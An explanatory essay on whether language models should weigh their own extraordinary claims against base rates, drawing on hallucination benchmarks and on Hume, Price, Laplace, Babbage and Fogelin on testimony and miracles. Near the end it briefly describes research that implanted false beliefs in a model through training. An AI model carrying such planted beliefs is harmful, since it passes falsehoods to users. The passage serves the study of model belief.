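# Should language models discount their own extraordinary claims using base rates?

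## What it means for a language model to check its own claim

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on a vast body of earlier writing. Occasionally it writes a sentence that, if true, would report a kind of event that almost never happens, or never has. A reader who saw that sentence in a newspaper with a mixed record of accuracy would weigh how unlikely the story was against how reliable the paper had been. Under the proposal, a model would do the same with its own sentence. It would treat the sentence as a report from a fallible source, consider how rarely such events occur, and flag the sentence for checking if it seemed too unlikely to accept from that source.

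The best-known examples come from GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender invented absurd questions for it, and Hofstadter published the answers that June in The Economist, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. GPT-3 gave October of 2016 as the date of the Golden Gate Bridge's second trip across Egypt, and 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 had read nothing about such events and babbled with no sense that it was babbling.

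This finding is dated, and people disputed it even at the time. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, prompted GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real" and questions about real events normally. GPT-3 then distinguished Hofstadter's questions from sensible ones. Commenters who repeated the exercise got messier results. In one run, GPT-3 labeled a question about President Harding's great-grandparents nonsense. But one of these commenters also reported that the newly released ChatGPT handled the whole set with no special instruction.

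Language models still miss subtler nonsense. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev that the model-comparison platform Arena published in 2026, consists of 100 questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Across 88 model configurations, the share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.4, reached 48%. The ranking is only a rough guide because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, and newer models have since replaced the leaders. Small models that run on a user's own device can do much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one such model, already in public use, invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise. It declined only 0.7% of 150 questions that did have answers.

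### Probable text and probable fact

The October date came out of the way a model writes. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one (usually by a weighted draw), adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

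Here each w is a token and the upright bar means "given". The product measures how well the words follow one another. A month or a year is a very probable continuation of "was transported for the second time across Egypt in" because one usually follows in sentences like that. "October" can therefore be likely as text even when the event described has a probability near zero. A true sentence also has a tiny probability as text if it is long, oddly worded, or about a village few people write about, and two paraphrases of the same fact get different probabilities.

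*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that five models' confidence scores barely distinguished sound questions from ones that assumed something false. It tested them on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which had a false premise. For each model, it calculated the chance that a randomly chosen sound question gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.58, and they answered the faulty questions as fluently as the sound ones. Asking a model directly whether the premise held helped a little. When asked this, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84.

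There is still reason to expect a separate check to help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a model writing a valid answer must in effect decide whether each candidate answer is valid, whereas a judge decides this for only one. They prove that, under stated conditions, a model's error rate in writing answers is at least about twice its error rate in judging whether an answer is valid. Because this is only a lower bound on writing errors, a model that judges well may still write falsehoods, and a separate check could catch those. However, the judging task in the proof mixes valid statements with random errors, which are presumably easier to spot than a false premise that someone on Reddit believed.

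### The vocabulary, with one example

Suppose that one in a thousand large bridges has been moved to another country. London Bridge, for example, has stood in Arizona since 1971. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a *base rate*, the frequency of a kind of event in a given class of cases. If nothing else is known about a particular bridge, the base rate is also the *prior probability* that it has been moved, before counting the model's claim as evidence.

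Suppose we ask a model whether each of 100,000 bridges has moved. It correctly reports 90 of the 100 that have moved, and wrongly reports a move for 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 bridges. The model answers about 99% of the questions correctly, but of the 1,089 bridges it reports as moved, only 90 have. The *posterior probability*, meaning the probability that a bridge has moved given that the model reports it has, is 90 in 1,089, or about 8%.

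Those 999 false reports are *hallucinations*, which Kalai and colleagues define as plausible falsehoods. If the model attached 90% confidence to each of its 1,089 reports, it would also have poor *calibration*, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Nine in ten claims held at 90% confidence should be true. If a bridge moved last month, the move may have happened after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The lack of any trace of the move in that data would then be very weak evidence that it didn't happen.

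Many hallucinations are unremarkable claims. When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A check for rarity can't catch that kind of error, because no date would be a remarkable birthday. The check applies to claims that a rare *kind* of event happened.

A commenter under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* used priors to explain GPT-3's behaviour. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary writing, so before reading a question GPT-3 should put the chance of nonsense at perhaps 1 in 10,000. The "yo be real" instruction raises that to something like 1 in 3. Both figures are guesses, but they show how much the starting point matters. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a reader who starts from 1 in 3 needs evidence with a *likelihood ratio* of 8, meaning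 it is 8 times more probable if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. A reader who starts from 1 in 10,000 needs a ratio of about 40,000. On this account, the instruction greatly reduced the evidence GPT-3 needed from the question itself, which somewhat weakens the reply to Hofstadter.

### The output as testimony

Suppose a language model writes that the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt in October 2016. Treating this output as testimony means asking how strongly the undisputed fact that the model wrote the sentence supports the claim about the bridge. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives the usual definition of testimony: a speaker asserts something to a listener. When a model checks its own claim, it is both the speaker and the listener who has to decide how much to trust what was said.

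Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a listener should initially trust a speaker. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that people are naturally inclined to believe what others tell them, and may rely on that inclination until they have a reason not to. C. A. J. Coady revived the view in 1992, arguing that people can verify only a small part of what they have learned from others without again relying on what others say. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarizes the position as holding that a listener needs no additional positive reason to trust someone.

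David Hume, whose maxim about miracles supplies the rule for weighing strange reports, thought that trust in testimony rests on experience of how often reports match the facts, and should rise and fall with it. Elizabeth Fricker observes in *Unreliable Testimony* that false testimony is always easy to run into, through lies or honest mistakes. To have reliable beliefs, a listener therefore needs a filter, conscious or not, that would block the false reports she might easily meet. Fricker doubts whether knowledge always requires this sort of reliability, but her filter describes reasonably well what a self-checking model would need to contain.

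The check hardly depends on whether Reid and Coady or Hume and Fricker are right about testimony. Reid and Coady trust testimony by default, but only in the absence of contrary evidence, and the implausibility of a story about a bridge crossing Egypt is such evidence. Hume and Fricker require grounds for trusting a source, and people have measured language models' track record.

### Witness or instrument

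A more recent dispute is over whether a language model can testify at all. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that it cannot. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that asserting something means taking responsibility for it and being ready to defend it and act on it. They borrow his example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child has said the words without making the claim. They argue that because nobody can hold a machine responsible, its outputs give no reason to believe anything until a person takes responsibility for them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion, that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing".

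Calling the model an instrument, like a thermometer, is also difficult because thermometers do not produce sentences. In a paper summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)*, Billy Wheeler counts some robots as capable of testimony because people can trust them as sources. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat factual answers from AI systems this way, trusting a date for the Battle of Hastings, checking where they can, and adjusting their trust to the subject. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, recommends modelling an AI as a human testifier where that is useful, whatever the AI really is.

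*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) focuses on the person using a machine rather than on the machine. Someone who sees a clock pointing to 1:55:06 normally interprets the reading instead of simply believing it, and concludes that it is about five to two. People can interpret a sentence in the same way, whether it comes from a human or a machine. They are then regarding the source as an instrument rather than as a testifier, whose sentences they would take at face value. By this standard, a model that checks its own claim interprets its sentence as an instrument reading.

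The arithmetic is the same whether or not the source means what it says or can be blamed for it. The bridge example used a base rate and two frequencies: how often the model reports a move that happened, and how often it reports one that did not. A smoke alarm and a gossip both have these two frequencies as well. Sparrow and Flenady's argument is relevant to who is responsible for a claim that passes the check and turns out false, which will be a person or a company.

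Iizuka gives a small model of what a filter can achieve with error rates alone. Let a system output true statements with probability *a*, and let the recipient correctly accept a true statement, or correctly ignore a false one, with probability *b*. The share of accepted statements that are true is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

With *a* at 60% and *b* at 90%, this comes to 93%. Out of 100 statements, the filter accepts 54 true ones and 4 false ones, and rejects 6 true ones. If *b* is only 50%, the filter accepts true and false statements at the same rate, so the accepted statements are no more accurate than the source. Iizuka has a human recipient in mind and leaves open whether human filters work on machine text. When the same network both writes and filters, whatever led it to write a falsehood may also lead it to approve it.

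A model may not revise its confidence as probability theory requires. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and found that they were highly confident and accurate when given true evidence, but responded inconsistently when the evidence conflicted. The base-rate check is meant for cases of conflict, where a claim is fluently stated but its base rate is tiny.

### Two ways to be wrong

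*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* points out that a Sudanese refugee nearly crossed the English Channel on foot in 2015 by walking through the railway tunnel underneath it. A commenter there said it took him about 11 hours. GPT-3 still made up the time of 18 hours and 33 minutes that it gave when Hofstadter asked about crossing the Channel on foot. But a later version of ChatGPT, which replied that the Channel is a body of water and cannot normally be crossed on foot, didn't mention the tunnel, which is the only way a person can walk across.

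The check involves a tradeoff between asserting extraordinary events that never happened and denying ones that did. The second error is harmful mainly when the model denies real news. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) measured a similar tradeoff on four benchmarks and several model families. Methods that made models better at rejecting questions with false premises consistently made them worse at answering questions with true ones. Overall accuracy fell when the two kinds of question were mixed in realistic proportions. The cause was the fact-checking step, which often rejected premises just because it could not verify them. A check built on base rates can make the same mistake, since rare events are often the hardest to verify.

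Whether a model runs the check while writing or afterwards, the steps follow one order:

1. Find the extraordinary claim. In GPT-3's answer this is the transport of the bridge; the month is a detail.
2. Choose a class of cases, estimate how often such an event occurs in it, and take that as the prior.
3. Estimate how often the model would make this claim if it were false. A question that presupposes the event pushes this figure up.
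4. Ask whether news of the event would have reached the model. The removal of the Golden Gate Bridge would have filled newspapers everywhere, so if it happened well before the knowledge cutoff, the training data should be full of it.
5. Combine these into a posterior probability, without counting the same evidence twice.
6. If the posterior is too low for a plain assertion, flag the claim, then look it up, qualify it or withdraw it.
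7. Try the whole procedure on rare events that did happen, and count how many of them it flags.

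## How to weigh a claim against the reliability of its source

David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748) gives the best-known rule for weighing how rare an event is against how likely its source is to be wrong. The rule works for some reports but fails badly for others. Hume's critics explained why, and their correction gives the formula a model would need to check its own claims.

### Hume's maxim

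Hume holds that experience justifies trusting witnesses, but experience also shows that the dead stay dead. When someone reports a resurrection, these two lessons conflict. Hume's maxim is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". He would ask whether it was more probable that the speaker was lying or mistaken, or that a dead man had really come back to life. He would then "always reject the greater miracle", meaning the less probable explanation.

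If "more miraculous" just means "less probable", the maxim compares two numbers. The philosopher Peter Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, derives the comparison. Let *m* be the probability of the event before anyone reports it, and let *f* be the probability that this kind of witness gets things wrong, which Millican takes Hume to treat as the same whatever happened. The probability that the event occurs and the witness reports it is *m*(1 − *f*). The probability that it does not occur and the witness reports it anyway is (1 − *m*)*f*. The report is more likely true than false when

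m(1 − f) > (1 − m)f.

Multiplying out leaves *mf* on both sides. Cancelling it gives *m* > *f*, so the event must have been more probable than an error, as Hume required.

Millican's example is a test for a genetic condition that one person in a million has. The test gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who don't. Suppose a billion people take it. Of the 1,000 who have the condition, 999 test positive. Of the 999,999,000 who don't, 999,999 also test positive. So only 999 of the 1,000,998 positive results are correct, or 1 in 1,002. The maxim gives the right answer here, because an error (one in a thousand) is far more probable than the condition (one in a million). Its threshold is also right. If one person in a thousand had the condition, the two probabilities would be equal, and half of the positive results would be correct.

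Most people who are told that the test is 99.9% reliable would think a patient who tested positive was almost certainly ill. Psychologists call this mistake the base rate fallacy. Millican credits Hume with anticipating it more than two centuries before Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous. The base rate matters for the model that reported on 100,000 bridges just as it does for the test.

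### Why people are right to believe lottery results

Richard Price, the minister who arranged the posthumous publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, replied to Hume that people accept very improbable reports all the time. He pointed out that the exact order in which lottery tickets are drawn is extremely improbable, yet an ordinary report is enough to establish it. He concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". *Hume's Abject Failure*, by the philosopher of science John Earman, reprints Price's reply along with later ones by Pierre-Simon Laplace and Charles Babbage.

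Price also imagined a newspaper that prints uncommon stories, such as a person reaching the age of 100 or dying by lightning, and gets two in three of them right. About six of every nine such stories would be true, so it would be absurd to reject each one because the event is rarer than an error by the paper. This is correct, but it depends on knowing the paper's record on *uncommon stories*. If two thirds of a model's extraordinary claims had turned out to be true, that figure would already reflect how rare the events were, and discounting the claims again would count the rarity twice. The 99.9% for the genetic test is instead the share of all people whom the test classifies correctly. A model's score on a general quiz is like the 99.9%, so it does not give the chance that a strange answer is true.

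Price then went too far in thinking that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, the odds are nine to one that anything he reports is true, even that the only black ball was drawn from a heap of 100. In 1,000 draws, the black ball should come up 10 times, and the witness will correctly report 9 of these. He will also call 99 of the 990 white balls black. So only 9 of his 108 reports of a black ball will be true, or 1 in 12.

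In 1814, Laplace worked out when Price's conclusion holds. In his example, a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn containing 1,000 numbers. The probability that 79 is drawn and the witness reports it correctly is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000. For the announcement to be false, another number must be drawn (999/1,000), the witness must misreport it (1/10), and he must pick 79 from the 999 wrong numbers (1/999). The product of these probabilities is 1/10,000. The odds are therefore nine to one that 79 was drawn, so the report has a 90% chance of being true.

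If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness reports white, the probability of a true report is again 9/10,000. But the probability of a false report rises to 999/10,000, because a witness who misreports a black ball can only call it white. The chance that the ball was white is 9 in 1,008, or under 1%. With a million balls in the urn, it falls to about 1 in 111,000.

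One formula covers both cases. Let there be *N* equally likely outcomes and a witness who is right with probability *p*. When the witness is wrong and this outcome did not occur, let *c* be the chance that he names it. Then

P(report is true) = p / (p + (N − 1)(1 − p)c).

If a witness's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the chance *c* that an error produces this particular report is 1/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of possible answers. *N* then cancels out, and the report is as likely to be true as the witness is to be right. If every error produces this same report, *c* is 1, and the report's credibility falls towards zero as *N* grows.

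Millican, in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, makes the same point with a newspaper that reports lottery results. A weekly lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a careless clerk notes down the right number 99 times in 100 and a random wrong one otherwise. Over 100,000 weeks, any given ticket should win 100 times, and the newspaper should report 99 of those wins correctly. In the other 99,900 weeks the clerk makes 999 mistakes, about one of which names this ticket. So 99 out of 100 announcements that it won are true. The figure is still 99% in a lottery with a million tickets, because the chance of a mistake naming the ticket falls in proportion to its chance of winning. Under Hume's maxim, though, the winner of the 1,000-ticket lottery should not believe the newspaper, because its 1% error rate is ten times the ticket's 0.1% chance of winning.

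Most cases lie between the test and the lottery. Millican imagines a daily draw with four outcomes, each 100 times rarer than the one before, and a newspaper that reports 97% of results correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong answers. The second most likely outcome has a prior probability of just under 1%, about a third of the newspaper's 3% error rate. Even so, reports of it are true 49% of the time, because only a third of the errors point to any one wrong outcome. Rarity still matters a great deal, since only about one in 10,000 reports of the rarest outcome is true.

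Under Millican's revised maxim, testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that particular event would be less probable than the event itself. The lottery report meets this requirement, because the probability of a false report naming this ticket is about 0.001%, well below the ticket's 0.1% chance of winning. The positive genetic test does not, because a false positive has a probability of 0.1%, far above the condition's 0.0001%.

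### What is left of Hume

Earman thinks little of Hume's argument is worth repairing. He objects, among other things, that Hume treats uniform experience as giving a miracle a probability of exactly zero, which no amount of evidence could then raise. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, points out that scientists spend time and money looking for events nobody has observed, such as the decay of a proton, which would make no sense if the probability were zero. Millican answers by citing a 1761 letter in which Hume wrote that proofs from uniform experience come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker one. Earman had quoted the sentence without that part.

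Earman also charges that the maxim is empty. Anyone applying it has already heard the witness, so both probabilities should take the testimony into account. The maxim then amounts to believing a report if it is more likely true than false. Earman proposed this reading in 1993 and counted its obviousness in its favor, since Hume was offering a general maxim, but by 2000 he was calling the result an "unhelpful tautology". Millican replies that Hume's phrase "of such a kind" refers to the usual reliability of a type of witness, weighed separately from the event. The maxim therefore has real content, as the genetic test shows.

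Gosiewski (2024), in *Hume's Maxim and Accepting Testimonies of Miracles*, also finds Earman's reading unconvincing, because Hume wanted to compare the testimony with how probable the event was on its own. But he doubts that testimony can be sorted neatly into types with a fixed reliability, since most of the relevant features, such as a witness's manner, are qualitative. The same difficulty arises for a language model, because its answers to leading questions about obscure villages have a different error rate from its answers in general.

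Millican seems to have the better reading of Hume, but Earman is right about what a person weighing a report has to do, and the revised maxim incorporates much of his point. Applying the maxim requires finding out how likely this particular false report was to arise, and no general principle gives that probability. A model checking its own claims should also follow Earman's advice never to set a prior at exactly zero. Otherwise, it could not accept a first-ever event even after reading a hundred reliable news reports of it.

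### The rule in terms of odds

The revised maxim sets a threshold, but a model also needs to calculate how far above or below it a claim falls, which is easy to do with odds. The odds on an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999.

Before the source reports anything, there are two ways in which the report could come about. Either the event happens and the source says so, which has probability P(true) × P(says it, if true), or it does not happen and the source says so anyway, which has probability P(false) × P(says it, if false). Once the report has arrived, only these two possibilities remain. Dividing the first by the second gives

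posterior odds = prior odds × P(says it, if true) / P(says it, if false).

This is the form of Bayes's theorem that the rest of the check uses. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and its denominator is the *false-report probability*, the chance that the source would make this particular claim if it were false. For the genetic test, the prior odds are 1 to 999,999 and the ratio is 0.999/0.001, or 999. The posterior odds are therefore 1 to 1,001, which is the same as the probability of 1 in 1,002 found above. For the lottery ticket, prior odds of 1 to 999 and a ratio of about 98,900 give posterior odds of 99 to 1.

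The revised maxim follows from this rule. The posterior odds are better than even only if the false-report probability is less than *m* × P(says it, if true) / (1 − *m*). Millican assumes that the event is less probable than its going unreported if it happened, so P(says it, if true) is less than 1 − *m*, and the false-report probability must be below *m*. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the false-report probability must be even lower if the source would rarely mention the event when it happened.

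Suppose a user asks a model for the last digit of a town's population, and the model, which gets such questions right 80% of the time, answers 7. With ten equally likely digits, the prior odds that the digit is 7 are 1 to 9. If the digit is 7, the model gives that answer with probability 0.8. If it is some other digit, the probability is about 0.022, because the model errs 20% of the time and one error in nine lands on 7. The likelihood ratio is therefore 36, and the posterior odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The posterior is the same for the whole population figure, provided the model is still right 80% of the time and its errors are still spread evenly over the wrong answers. The exact figure may have had a prior of 1 in 10,000, but that is no reason to flag it.

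Suppose a user asks in what year a meteorite struck the church in a certain village, and the model names a year. The claim to check is that a meteorite struck the church at all, which we give a prior probability of one in a million. If the strike happened, the model names a year with probability 0.9. If it did not, the model accepts the premise and names a year half the time. The small model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* did so even more often. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, so the answer raises the probability of a strike only from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 556,000.

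The result changes if the user asks only for a short history of the church and the model brings up the meteorite unprompted. Suppose it would mention a real strike half the time and would invent one in 1 of every 100,000 such histories. The ratio is then 50,000, and the posterior probability is about 5%. If inventions were as rare as 1 in 10 million, the posterior would be 83%. All of these inputs are guesses, but they show that the posterior depends almost entirely on the false-report probability, which can differ by a factor of millions between two prompts that lead to the same sentence.

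The user's question is also evidence. Someone who asks *when* the meteorite struck may have read about it in a local paper, and the prior should reflect that. But a model that simply repeats the question's premise has not confirmed it, because the premise came from the user.

### Why false wonders come easily

Price and Laplace both saw that errors are not always spread evenly across the possible wrong answers. Price described a group of people who bet that a particular number will be drawn first in a lottery. If someone who knew about the bet but had no stake in it reported that this number was drawn, the group would hesitate to believe him. They would believe the same report from a stranger who had never heard of the bet, because he probably could have got that number only from the draw itself. A model given a leading prompt is like the person who knows about the bet, because the prompt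 has already supplied an answer.

Laplace calculated a similar case. Suppose his witness has a reason to announce 79, perhaps a large stake on it, so that he picks it in one of every nine false reports instead of one in 999. The probability of a false announcement of 79 rises from 1/10,000 to 111/10,000, and the credibility of the report falls from 90% to 7.5%. If he also always reports 79 correctly when it wins, credibility recovers only to 10 in 121, or about 8%. The report became less credible because the witness's errors now favored 79, even though the number was just as improbable and he was as truthful overall.

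Some claims attract errors without any prompt. Price noted that people would immediately believe that ticket 1,500 was the first drawn in a lottery but would hesitate over ticket 1. They hesitate because a striking story tempts people to make it up, even though both draws are equally likely. This was a large concession to Hume. Earman observes that an argument against religious miracles needs only the fact that such events excite a love of wonder, which makes false reports of them common.

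People who love wonder wrote much of the data that language models are trained on, although the models themselves have no such love. In the film *X-Men: The Last Stand* (2006), a villain tears the Golden Gate Bridge loose and carries it to Alcatraz. Summaries and reviews of the film describe this in plain declarative sentences. A model trained on such sentences is presumably more likely to write that the bridge has moved than to write an equally false statement that nobody has imagined. Novels, hoaxes, jokes and myths should likewise make a model more likely to state the wonders people like to tell than other falsehoods. Earman notes a parallel among people who say that aliens abducted them. Many describe similar captors and medical examinations, and he takes the resemblance as evidence of the influence of television and the press.

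The effect is probably uneven. Many sentences about a famous film scene identify it as fiction, and a model can learn those too. It may be more likely to present a hoax as fact if few people wrote about or debunked it.

### What agreement between witnesses adds

Hume doubted that testimony could ever support a religious miracle, however many people gave it. In 1838 Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, calculated how many witnesses it would take. In his simplest example, the odds against a resurrection are 200 billion to 1, and six witnesses who do not know one another each make a mistake once in 100 statements. The chance that all six are mistaken is one in a trillion, which is one fifth of the chance of the resurrection. The odds rule gives nearly the same answer. Each witness contributes a ratio of 99, and 99⁶ divided by 200 billion is about 4.7, so the odds are about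 4.7 to 1 in favor of the resurrection.

Babbage's fuller calculation starts from *m* deaths without a return to life. He takes the probability that the next person will return as 1/(*m* + 2), which makes the odds 1 to *m* + 1. If each witness tells one falsehood for every ten truths, *n* independent witnesses multiply those odds by 10ⁿ. With *m* at a trillion, 12 witnesses fall just short of even odds, and 13 raise them to about 10 to 1. Babbage set a stricter condition for meeting Hume's challenge, requiring the remaining chance that the witnesses are wrong to be smaller than the original chance of the miracle. 10ⁿ must therefore exceed (*m* + 1)², which is slightly more than 10²⁴. Babbage correctly calculates that this takes 25 witnesses, or 13 if they tell one falsehood for every hundred truths.

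The witnesses need not be very reliable. Earman shows that the posterior probability approaches certainty as their number grows, as long as each one is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. If each witness reports the event 66% of the time when it has occurred and 60% of the time when it has not, each report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Yet 145 such reports would make a one-in-a-million event more likely than not.

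Agreement on an arbitrary detail is especially strong evidence. Laplace considered two independent witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21 in 22. If it held 100, the probability is 2,079 in 2,080, because two witnesses who err independently will rarely name the same wrong number.

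All of this depends on the witnesses being independent. If there is one chance in 1,000 that a single hoax has fooled every witness, the false-report probability for the whole group can never fall below one in 1,000. Even a million witnesses then cannot supply a ratio above 1,000. Millican adds that independence has to be *known*. When followers of one religion all report a miracle that favors it, he thinks it will nearly always be more reasonable to suspect collusion or a shared delusion. Earman thinks independent witnesses could in principle be arranged, but he does not believe alien abduction stories, however many people tell them.

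Twenty-five answers from the same model to the same question are weaker evidence than the testimony of Babbage's 25 independent witnesses, because the answers come from one network trained on one body of text and are likely to share errors. Two different models are a better check, but they too may have learned from the same web pages, so how often their errors coincide needs to be measured. Even a matching detail of the kind Laplace described is no longer strong evidence if both models copied it from the same source.

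### Several wonders from one source

A single answer may contain several extraordinary claims. In *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* (2003), the philosopher Robert Fogelin imagined a man called Henry who tells many stories about meeting celebrities. Henry says he ran into Woody Allen in a bookshop, sat next to Desmond Tutu on a flight to London, and met Osama bin Laden at a disco in Beirut. Each story is believable on its own, but as the list grows, Henry's friends stop believing any of them. Fogelin calls this the "reverse method", in which listeners respond to a sufficiently improbable report by lowering their opinion of the witness instead of accepting the event. He argues that only the degree of improbability matters, wherever it comes from, so the method must apply at least as well to a single report of a miracle.

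In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew reworks the example with numbers. Each meeting has a prior probability of 1%, and so does the hypothesis that Henry is an extravagant liar. Henry tells a given story with probability 80% if it happened or if he is a liar, and never tells it otherwise.

| Stories told | Probability that the first meeting happened | Probability that Henry is a liar |
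|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Two | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| Three | 1.0% | 99.99% |

Henry's first story makes it much more likely both that the meeting happened and that he is lying. Both probabilities can rise because the story rules out what had been the most probable case, that Henry is honest and met nobody. A report can therefore damage a witness's reputation and still be evidence for the event. Later stories favor the lie, because dishonesty would explain all of them, whereas an honest Henry would need a new coincidence for each one. By the third story, the probability of each meeting is barely above the 1% it started with. McGrew concludes that Henry loses his credibility because he tells many independent stories, and that the case therefore doesn't support dismissing a single report because its prior is low.

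McGrew's numbers support Fogelin more than this suggests. Suppose Henry tells just one story, with a prior of one in a million, which is the prior probability of all three meetings together. If everything else stays the same, the probability that he is a liar is again 99.99%. The story ends up with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, the same as for the three meetings together. On these assumptions, it does not matter where the improbability comes from. McGrew is still right that the prior alone cannot settle the question. The single story ends up so improbable because the calculation assumes that a lying Henry would tell it 80% of the time. If a liar would tell that particular story only once in 10 million times, it would be believable.

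For a language model, the counterpart of "Henry is a liar" is that the model invented the whole passage, perhaps because it has no information about the person. Suppose a user asks for a biography of a little-known man, and there is a 5% chance that the model will invent it. Each of several remarkable episodes has a prior of 1 in 1,000. A biography based on real information would mention each episode half the time if it happened and never if it didn't, while an invented biography would include any particular episode 1% of the time. If the biography contains one such episode, the chance that it happened is 49%. With two, the chance for each drops to 4.6%, and with three, to 0.3%. A model that checked each claim separately, starting each time from the same 5% chance of invention, would give every one of them 49%.

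Confirming one claim should also raise confidence in the others. If a search confirms the first of two episodes, the chance that the second happened rises from 4.6% to about 98%, because an invented biography would be very unlikely to include a real extraordinary event by chance. That figure is too high for a real model, which can mix accurate and invented claims in the same paragraph, so the increase should be smaller.

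The episodes also have to be independent. Roy Sullivan, a park ranger in Virginia, survived seven lightning strikes between 1942 and 1977. He worked outdoors in the mountains, which put him at far higher risk every year than most people, so multiplying the ordinary risk of a strike by itself seven times would wrongly make his story look impossible. When one cause can explain several unlikely events, they should count as closer to one event.

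Two claims that are ordinary on their own can be extraordinary together. Laplace gave the example of two witnesses, one who reports seeing a man dead two weeks ago and another who reports seeing him alive yesterday. To show that such a combination should lower confidence in the reports, he used two urns, one with a million white balls and the other with a million black ones. Someone draws a ball from one urn, drops it into the other, and then draws from that second urn. Two witnesses, each right nine times in ten, report one draw apiece, and both say "white". Taken alone, each report has a 90% chance of being true. But for both to be true, the second draw must have picked the one white ball among a million black ones, and the probability of that, given the two reports, is about 1 in 222,000. A language model creates the same problem if it writes that a man died in 1950 and, three paragraphs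 later, that he gave a speech in 1952, and a check that looks at one sentence at a time will miss the conflict.

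## How to choose the claims to check and set their prior probability

The odds rule requires a single claim and a prior probability for it, but ordinary prose doesn't isolate its claims or state their priors. An extraordinary claim may be in a subordinate clause, where nobody looks for it. Its prior can also vary by many orders of magnitude depending on the class of cases used to estimate it.

### Finding the extraordinary claim

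Suppose a model writes this about a family bakery: "Moreau's opened on 14 March 1961 with a 380-kilogram oven from Turin. It closed for two years after the evacuation of Lyon in 1994, and reopened with 23 seats." The passage makes at least six claims: the opening date, the oven's weight, where the oven came from, the closure, the evacuation and the number of seats. Five are about the bakery, and the other is that a city of more than 400,000 people was evacuated, which the passage mentions only to explain the closure.

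Splitting a text into single claims reveals the evacuation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this for a different purpose in *Believe It or Not*. They had written multi-paragraph descriptions of worlds in which some false fact was true. They turned each clause into a one-sentence claim and had Claude Sonnet 4 rephrase the results, so that they could use them with a method that edits a model one fact at a time. A splitter has to keep the words that show what kind of claim it is. For example, "In the film, a villain carries the Golden Gate Bridge to Alcatraz" is true, but it becomes a false, extraordinary claim without "In the film". The claims also need to stay on one list, because two ordinary claims may contradict each other.

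The next step is to work out what each claim would mean for the rest of the world. If Lyon was evacuated, hundreds of thousands of people had to live somewhere else, apparently for long enough to close a bakery for two years. Some claims need a little arithmetic before their implications are clear, even when they mention no event, such as "In 2024, four in ten people in Portugal were under the age of ten." Portugal has about 10.7 million people and about 85,000 births a year, so children under ten should number about 850,000, or 8% of the population. The sentence could be true only if births had run at five times that rate for a decade or more than eight million older people had died or left.

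Models can work out a claim's indirect consequences, at least when a question prompts them to. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it for rough estimates of quantities such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. The implanted beliefs usually carried over into such estimates. Training a model to believe a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

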